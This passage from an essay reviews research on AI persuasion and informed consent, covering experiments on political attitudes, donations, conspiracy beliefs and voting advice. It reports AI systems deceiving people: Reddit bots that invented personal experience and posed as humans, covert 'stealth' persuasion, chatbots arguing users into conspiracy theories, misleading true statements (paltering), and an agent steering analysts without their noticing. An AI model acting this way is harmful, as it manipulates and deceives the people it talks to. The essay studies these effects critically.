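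No individual outperformed the AI either. The best human persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 in the first two experiments. Each person held too few conversations for a precise estimate, and the method pulls individual results towards the group average. But even without that adjustment, only three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

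The AI also changed more people's minds. Of the listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

By these figures, the uncoached debaters were about two-thirds as persuasive as the AI, and the random laypeople a little over a third. A campaign using human volunteers against an AI system might resemble the weaker rival in the jury theorem example, who restored only part of the majority's lost accuracy. However, points of agreement don't translate directly into votes.

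### Slowing the AI down

Elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead in persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to replies of about 55 words and made them wait about 92 seconds before each one.

The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's, although its conversations had almost as many turns.

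When both sides had about the same number of words and amount of time, the AI was about as persuasive as people who had 16 hours of paid research and a coach. That is still impressive, since few sellers are so well prepared. But it suggests that the AI's lead without those limits came from how much it could write and how fast, rather than from a better choice of what to say. An AI with different instructions might still have done better with short messages, because the one in the experiment followed a strategy that depends on providing a lot of information.

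The restriction changed both the length and the speed of replies, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A 294-word reply that arrived after a minute and a half might have been as persuasive as an instant one.

### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead comes from the number of checkable factual claims it makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders.

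Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI was restricted, listeners rated its arguments about 12 points weaker, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by a similar amount. Their enjoyment and sense that the AI understood them fell only about half as much.

However, nobody randomly varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. A shorter message has less room for facts, but also less room for explanations and replies to objections. The groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. Debaters who had researched an issue for eight hours probably knew more facts than random laypeople, but they were probably also better at arguing.

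The coached debaters did as well as the restricted AI, which fits the explanation rather badly. The reported increase after coaching implies that they made only four or five claims per conversation, while the restricted AI made about 12. Cutting the AI's claims to a third, from 37 to 12, went with a loss of 4.2 points. If only the number of claims mattered, we might have expected the debaters to trail the restricted AI by three or four points. They may have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by responding better to what the listener said.

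Other experiments make it more plausible that providing information persuades people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and found that instructing the model to provide information was the most effective strategy they tried. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) interprets their results as showing that factual richness was one of the main things that made models persuasive. The results are evidence for the strategy as a whole, since the instruction may have changed more than the number of facts.

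Confident wording is another possible explanation. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words like "absolutely" and "completely" than people did, and that persuaders who used more of these words got more compliance. But the AI systems in the 2026 study used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this difference did not reduce the AI systems' lead.

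If making more claims does cause more persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular listener, or listeners might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

If each claim adds a little because it is true and relevant, this is rational persuasion, and the listener may come to understand the matter better. If only the length of the list impresses listeners, as forty points in favour of the lease might impress the householder, it is manipulation on Noggle's account. An AI system's lead over human persuaders could therefore reflect either informed agreement or manufactured consent, and we cannot tell which from experiments that measure only how far people's views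 moved. It also matters whether listeners can spot false claims, because a false claim may be as persuasive as a true one.

### Real donations and the follow-up

Changing someone's opinion on a policy is easier than getting them to give something up, and earlier research had found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested whether AI could raise real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve.

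People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a control chat, while the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

This is better evidence about consent than a rating on a scale, because participants gave up money. But the money was a small bonus from the researchers, and losing part of it is very different from committing to fifteen years of payments. The canvassers also worked by text, though much of their experience was probably in spoken conversation.

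In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still significantly larger, by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

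Some of the effect survived for months, which suggests that participants were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but most of it had gone. This is reassuring about a single conversation on politics, since people usually have time to reconsider before they vote, but less so about sales, because a seller needs the effect to last only until the customer signs. A right to cancel within a month would help if persuasion faded within that time, but the follow-up came too late to show how soon the decline began.

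### Whether it helps to know the listener

The solar seller's most troubling ability was predicting how a particular householder would react to each sentence. Experiments on personalised persuasion are the closest test of this, and their results are mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) points out that in the large 2025 experiments on political persuasion, tailoring arguments to people's demographic details or initial opinions made only a small difference. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise reports that large studies have found little benefit from targeting individuals compared with using a strong general prompt. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones.

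AI systems are also persuasive without personalisation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made decisions in a fictional scenario about which they had no prior knowledge or opinions. The results suggest that an AI assistant is more likely than an expert to persuade people, even when the assistant does not tailor its messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperformed people in appeals for donations at different levels of personalisation.

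None of this rules out the solar seller example. A company with a household's electricity bills and a record of past conversations might predict its reactions much better than a system given only a few facts about someone's age and politics. Even a system that starts with no personal information can tailor its replies to what the listener types, so the comparison is between more and less tailoring rather than between tailoring and none.

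### What kind of gap the lead reveals

The 2026 experiments show a real capability gap, but it is narrower than the one in the solar lease example. The AI could produce relevant facts much faster than its human rivals or its listeners could. Listeners often hadn't heard these facts before, and the facts arrived faster than anyone could check them. The study does not show that the AI had special insight into individual minds or near-complete control over the answer, since just over half of the listeners who began as opponents did not become supporters.

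On the understanding and manipulation views, a gap in speed alone may be a problem for consent, because a householder can sign before working out what the facts imply. The strict gap view gets less support, because if limiting the AI to 55 words every 90 seconds brings it down to the level of a good debater, the householder can get some of the same protection by reading slowly and taking a week to answer.

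The participants were volunteers paid to keep talking, and it may be hard to get the same attention from people outside a survey. They also did not know the persuaders. A friend or family doctor might do better against AI than these strangers did, and so might an experienced salesperson, a group the researchers did not test. The chat software probably also put the human persuaders at a slight disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the listener had replied. A human seller with a file of ready-made answers could narrow the gap in speed.

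The results may not carry over to speech. A person or a machine would take about two minutes to speak 294 words at an ordinary pace, and the householder can interrupt.

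## Whether AI persuasion works outside experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to listen to their AI persuaders, but voters aren't paid to read a campaign's messages. Whether the alarm about AI and elections is justified therefore depends on how much of the laboratory effect remains when people can ignore the messages.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best test so far comes from the political scientist Joshua Kalla. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

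- **Stealth:** a custom-built chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without announcing that it was doing so.
- **Control:** participants used an unmodified chatbot.
- **Overt:** participants used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

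Kalla's earlier work had suggested larger effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Kalla now thinks that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. A survey experiment measures the effect of such a conversation, but not how many people would have one. If only 5% of a chatbot's users did, an effect of 21 points on each of them would average about 1 point across all users.

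The experiment covered one economic policy and one chatbot over eight weeks. The stealth chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, which may have been rare for people who use a chatbot for recipes and work emails. The result could therefore reflect how rarely it argued rather than how badly. Because it always argued against a view the person already held, the experiment also provides little evidence about people who had no view to begin with.

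The estimate is also imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier attitudes would narrow this, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a few times the estimate, which is still far below 0.36.

Timing may explain some of the difference, since the overt conversation came last and persuasion fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at that rate, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, four times the stealth effect.

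One point is also not obviously "little" by campaign standards. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Opinions on a policy are easier to move than votes, but a company that could shift all its users by one point would, without anyone seeing it, have about as much influence as a conventional campaign.

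Kalla's reassurance also applies better to politics than to sales. The householder chose to open the solar seller's chat, so their situation is like the overt group's.

### The Reddit experiment

In an earlier field experiment, the participants did not know they were being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

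*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. Other language models guessed a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and some of the accounts used these guesses to tailor their replies. For each post, the system generated sixteen candidate replies, had a language model compare them, and posted the winner after a random delay. The instructions told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

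The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, reports that the AI comments were better than people at changing minds. The team's preprint is no longer available, so this is weak evidence of the effect's size.

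The comments themselves survive. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the user | 93.3% |
| Citing outside sources | 74.8% |
| Claiming authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to the user's identity | 46.1% |
| Claiming an identity of its own | 42.9% |

Jaidka and Ahmed also found that most of the AI comments contained cues that encourage faulty reasoning, such as a vivid case offered as evidence that something is common. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human comments made no claim to authority. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same discussions. They used another language model to label the tactics, and people checked only some of the labels. The frequency of a tactic also does not show that it changed anyone's mind.

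The third row matters most for consent. An AI system has no personal experience, so any claim to have it is false. A user who changed their mind because of what a trauma counsellor told them was relying on a counsellor who did not exist. This is wrong on the fair-dealing view alone. Because the solar seller never lied, the experiment is a poor guide to that harder case.

### Agreeing to be persuaded

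People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked others to change their minds, but they had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to hear arguments from machines posing as people, which the forum's rules prohibited. This suggests separating consent to the conclusion, such as signing a lease, from consent to the attempt at persuasion.

A person can agree to a persuasion attempt without validly agreeing to its result, and the reverse is also possible. The householder agreed to hear a sales pitch, but may not have validly agreed to the lease. Someone using Kalla's stealth chatbot might come to support a policy for excellent reasons without having agreed to let the chatbot try to change their opinions for eight weeks.

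Persuasion doesn't usually need permission. A neighbour who brings up a local tax over the fence has not wronged anyone, and a vote is still valid if the voter was influenced by a leaflet they never asked for. But the listener can see that the neighbour is trying to persuade them and discount the argument, while someone who thinks a chatbot is simply answering questions has no reason to. So a lack of consent to being persuaded does not automatically invalidate the resulting agreement, but hiding the attempt removes one of the listener's main defences and makes that agreement more doubtful.

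Many people seem to care about the persuasion attempt itself. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue. In some versions a human campaigner adapted arguments to their concerns to change their opinion, and in others an AI chatbot did. The paper reports a penalty for trying to persuade people and another for using AI. Jaidka and Ahmed add that individual permission may not be enough in a forum, because its members share an expectation that they are talking to one another.

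### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. The systems work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change voters' minds.

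In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a campaign that reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that after a conversation with a partisan chatbot, about one in 25 American participants switched the candidate they intended to vote for, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland. At a reply rate of 1.7%, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. If one in 25 of those people switched, as in the laboratory, the campaign would gain 68 supporters, or 0.07% of the people it texted. If only those who stayed for an hour were open to persuasion, it would gain between 7 and 14.

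David Rand, one of the researchers behind the experiments Vanguard describes, cautions that voting intentions are not votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) partly answers this worry because it found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes, but it is also an experiment.

The texts can still be useful to a campaign despite a low reply rate. Simon, who thinks attention is the main bottleneck, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, and 68 votes can decide a town council seat, but this is far from controlling an electorate.

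### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Chatbots that give voting advice don't have this problem, because the voter starts the conversation. Estimates of how many people seek such advice depend heavily on the question asked. The figures below come from CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (2026), and Asharq Al-Awsat's report on a Yale University study, *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study").

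| Group | What they reported or did | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Pew Research Center) | Used AI for election information | 8% | CITP Blog |
| US adults (NCoC and the Carter Center) | Used AI for election information | 40% | CITP Blog |
| UK voters before the May 2026 local elections | Had used a chatbot to decide how to vote | Nearly 5% | Erikson |
| Dutch citizens before the October 2025 election | Planned to use chatbot voting advice | 10% | Erikson |
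| Weekly chatbot users in the Yale study | Asked for help choosing a candidate | 36% | Asharq Al-Awsat |

The Yale figure comes from about 2,500 people who already used chatbots every week and were taking part in a study about elections, so it does not describe voters in general.

Chatbots seem more likely to recommend a candidate when users have shared their views. CITP Blog, from a Princeton University research centre, reports an audit in which 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms. Only 2 of the 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. In the Yale study, Grok was the only one of four chatbots that regularly recommended candidates to people who had not described their views, doing so in 14% of those conversations. Once people had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a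 candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

The Princeton audit also compared ChatGPT's answers with its memory of the user switched on and off. With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations more towards the user's own party, mainly through what they emphasised. The researchers call these results preliminary. A slant this small is unlikely to convert anyone and would tend to confirm what people already think. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* likewise found that models had no detectable persuasive effect unless instructed to argue a side.

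Outside experiments, chatbots' mistakes may be a bigger problem than their persuasion. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported just before the midterms that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Before the 2025 Dutch election, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often, and it warned voters not to use them for advice. In a follow-up study of municipal elections, chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones.

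A bias shared by AI systems can damage an election even if nobody intended it. If a tenth of voters consult systems that favour the same two parties, those voters' errors have a common cause and won't cancel out as Condorcet's theorem requires. Voters also find it harder to discount advice from a source with no obvious stake in the result than from one with a clear stake, such as the insurance industry.

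Erikson still thinks chatbot voting advice is worth keeping. Conventional voting guides tend to attract educated people who already follow politics, while a chatbot can answer a beginner's questions at any hour. She therefore considers Brazil's March 2026 ban on all such advice too broad and prefers independent audits.

### Whether real-world effects are missing

Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, we should be able to see it working. He points out that:

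- US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and acknowledged that they weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly.
- If AI messages had caused a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.
- None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many faked engagement by replying to their own posts.

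His explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion". Their participants volunteer their attention, and may not hold their views very strongly.

This explanation fits Kalla's results well, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The failure of an advertisement made with AI is only weak evidence about conversations, and the polls are weaker evidence still. Suppose that the 8% of American adults in the Pew figure had all talked to a partisan chatbot, that every chatbot had supported the same party, and that one in 25 of these people had switched. That would have moved about 0.3% of adults, too few to detect with a four-point polling error. But this calculation also supports Tadepalli's practical conclusion, because an effect that small would not overthrow democracy.

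The best reply to the objection about reach is that future systems may not have to interrupt anyone. People already ask chatbots for advice, and *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could also target a person's allies and nearly all the information they see. A householder who distrusts the seller might still listen to a friend whom the same system had persuaded. This claim is about systems with much more access than today's, so the midterms neither support nor refute it.

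Persuasion may also be happening without people noticing. An Anthropic experiment, described in Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions"), gives this some support. Fifty professional analysts used an AI agent to help evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue persuasively for that option without distorting the data, and give way if the evidence favoured the other.

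The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, a coin flip would have matched their choices half the time, so the agent could shift the share choosing a given option by about 72 percentage points. Yet 52% of the analysts thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Although 77% had borrowed its arguments, only 15% openly acknowledged doing so.

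This comes closer to the solar seller than anything in the political experiments, because the agent had to be truthful and still had a great deal of control. But the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences and picked questions that experts could reasonably answer either way. The range fell to 18 points on whether to expand the programme, where the analysts could compare their results with a threshold. Expansion was supported by 54% when the agent recommended it and 36% when it advised against it. People are easier to steer, and perhaps less likely to notice, when they have no firm basis for choosing.

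A third reply is that it is too early to tell. Campaigns were still experimenting with AI texting in 2026, and OpenAI's 2024 report concerned much weaker models. This is reasonable, but the same could be said of any missing effect. To be useful, the reply needs a date by which the effect should appear or a measurable prediction.

### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is mostly about how many people a persuader can get into a conversation and how far the conversation moves them. Campaigns could measure both by texting voters and randomly assigning those who reply to a persuasive chat or a control chat. An independent pollster could later ask both groups how they voted. If the effect among those who replied was as large as in the laboratory but the reply rate stayed near 1.7%, Tadepalli would be right about elections, even though the laboratory results were accurate.

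The important evidence on voting advice is how people use it. Chatbot companies could report how often users ask for help choosing, and researchers could randomly encourage some voters to consult a chatbot, then compare their choices with those of voters who weren't encouraged. Repeating Kalla's experiment with several policies, undecided participants and a chatbot that people already trust would show whether his result depends on the conditions he chose. The time-lag reply would be much less convincing if the share of people seeking advice had barely grown by the 2028 elections, despite better models.

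Companies that sell leases could already collect much of the evidence. A company that sells through a chatbot can count how many visitors sign and how many later cancel. It can also compare different scripts at almost no cost, but it has little reason to publish the results.

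## Whether people persuaded by AI are better informed

A company can't tell from signatures and cancellations whether its chatbot taught customers anything, though the chatbot may well have done so. Much of AI systems' advantage over human persuaders seems to come from the number of facts they supply, so someone who agrees to a lease after talking to a chatbot might know more about it than someone who agreed after reading a leaflet. On the understanding view, that would make the chatbot user's consent better.

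### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that people persuaded by AI are better informed comes from people who believed things that were almost certainly false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut that evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes in all.

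On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points more than control chats did in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. Two months later, their belief had not changed significantly since the conversation. In the British experiments on political issues, well under half of the effect remained after one month. Evidence may have a longer-lasting effect when it settles a question than when it merely favours one side, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

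A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. So these people moved towards the truth after hearing accurate answers to the reasons they gave for their beliefs, which is about as close to rational persuasion as an experiment is likely to get. The psychologist Robbie Sutton objected, in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. That is a fair point about the size of the effect, but those participants may still have been better informed than before.

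Other researchers have extended the method. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that it works on beliefs with a very long history. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that it also works on theories about events that are still unfolding, which is more surprising because little evidence against such theories exists yet. One suggested explanation is that these beliefs were not yet firmly held.

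### Taking the facts away

To find out which part of the conversation mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one feature at a time. Their first experiment included these versions:

| What the AI did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Argued with facts and evidence, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| Tried to inform people rather than persuade them | 11.6 |
| Kept its replies short | 13.8 |
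| Took part in what the researchers presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse. In a second experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points and a full conversation by 14.6, compared with 1.4 for a chat about something else. The effect therefore doesn't depend on wearing people down over several rounds.

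The second row of the table matters most for consent. An AI told to inform people changed their minds about as much as one told to persuade them, so the persuasive AI probably did not succeed by using tricks. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking also changed their minds more, as we would expect if they were responding to reasons. So did people who trusted AI more, but even those with little trust in it moved by about 11 points.

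Two features of the design weaken these conclusions. The AI that left out facts also told more stories and appealed more to empathy, which may have put some people off. And the comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points. The short replies contained about a third fewer claims and were at least as persuasive. This is some evidence against the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims, but the experiment could have missed a modest drop in persuasiveness.

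Still, there is a strong case that AI persuasion can improve consent. A householder who wrongly believed that solar panels produce nothing on cloudy days would be better able to judge a solar lease after a conversation like these.

### How persuasion and accuracy pulled apart

In all these experiments, the AI argued for the side with the better evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers the more common case, in which people can reasonably disagree. Its British participants discussed 707 political issues with AI systems that argued for an assigned side. The researchers used AI tools to assess 466,769 factual claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and compared the tools' ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

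Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But most of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (pp) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
| An instruction to provide information, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | +2.3 | For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
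| A newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | 12.5 pp fewer accurate claims |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect (open-source models) | +2.3 | 2.2 pp fewer accurate claims |
| Training on persuasive past conversations (open-source models) | +0.3, which could be chance | 4.9 pp more accurate claims |

Choosing replies by their predicted effect is the closest any of these experiments comes to the solar seller. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the AI wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added only about 0.6 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Tailoring arguments to the listener added about 0.4 points on average. Prediction helped,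 but not nearly enough to let the AI choose the listener's answer.

The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 and 16.0% across all conditions. The listener would therefore hear about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, but also about 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9. Whether the listener is better informed depends on whether they can tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

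False claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. An AI that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones. If so, a seller who stuck to the truth would be almost as persuasive. That makes honesty easier to demand, but demanding it would do little to limit persuasion.

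### Voters in three countries

In a second large study, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that supported particular candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find*. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by up to about 10 points. About a third of the American effect remained a month later, Vanguard reports.

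These chatbots also relied on evidence. Those told to avoid facts were far less persuasive, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents. Rand thinks the models probably reflect their training data, since several studies have found more inaccurate content on right-leaning parts of the internet. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that the imbalance appeared "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

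This is a problem for the fair-dealing view, which mainly addresses persuaders who know their claims are false. A campaign could tell its chatbot to be honest, and the chatbot could follow that instruction as well as it could, yet its listeners would still end up with more false beliefs than the other side's listeners. On Dougherty's version of the view, the campaign would have failed in its duties if it could reasonably have checked the claims. But voters end up with the same false beliefs whether or not anyone was at fault.

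### Talking people into conspiracy theories

If facts persuade people because they are true, AI should be much worse at promoting false beliefs than at correcting them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A fact-checking system classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

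| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the AI was about as good at leading people away from the truth as towards it, unless it had to be accurate. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and lowered belief in it by 14 points.

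The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Participants also seemed more careful in public than in private. The share who said they would post support for the theory on social media fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points after any of the systems argued for it. Some participants may have kept doubts that their belief ratings did not show.

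The third row of the table is the most relevant to a seller that never lies. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. In about 15% of the conversations with this instruction, the AI did not argue for the theory, often because it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

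About 6% of the accurate version's claims were still false, but false claims don't seem to explain all of the remaining effect. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 5.1 points on average. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a persuader might correctly say that a government has lied before but leave out that several investigations found no evidence of this particular plot.

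A rule against false statements therefore seems to protect people best when the persuader is arguing for a false conclusion, because accurate facts tend to undermine the case. It would protect the householder less, because a persuader can give many accurate reasons to lease solar panels, even panels that will lose this household money.

### What listeners notice

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign in their 2026 experiments that listeners noticed inaccurate claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, and persuasion was about as strongly associated with one as with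 the other.

The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because the researchers checked the claims with an automated system, and its mistakes would tend to weaken the measured correlation. Some listeners may also have doubted a claim without concluding that anyone had made it up. But if people could reliably spot false claims, the correlation would have been much stronger.

The conspiracy experiments offer similar evidence. In the first, participants said the AI that promoted the theory gave them more new information than the AI that argued against it (6.2 versus 5.1 on a ten-point scale). They also rated its arguments as stronger and considered the two AIs about equally unbiased. This finding is less certain than the belief changes, because the paper also reports that, across all four experiments, people rated the AI more highly when it argued against the theory.

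A false claim can feel more informative than a true one because people are less likely to have heard a made-up fact before.

### Four ways of being better informed

Being "better informed" can mean at least four things, and researchers have measured some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Outcome | Which views of consent need it | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | None | Ratings of how much people felt they had learned |
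| Holding true beliefs | The understanding view, for facts that matter to the decision, and the manipulation view, where the persuader caused the mistake | Belief in conspiracy theories and answers to quiz questions, but much less about policies and candidates |
| Seeing both sides | The understanding view, if the drawbacks are material, and the fair-dealing view, if the listener would reasonably expect to hear them | Very little |
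| Being able to assess the case | The manipulation view, since rational persuasion requires it, and the moderate gap view, since it limits the persuader's control | Mostly indirect evidence, such as whether people notice false claims |

Feeling informed is the easiest outcome to measure and the least useful. It might even do harm, because a householder who feels well informed has less reason to get a second opinion.

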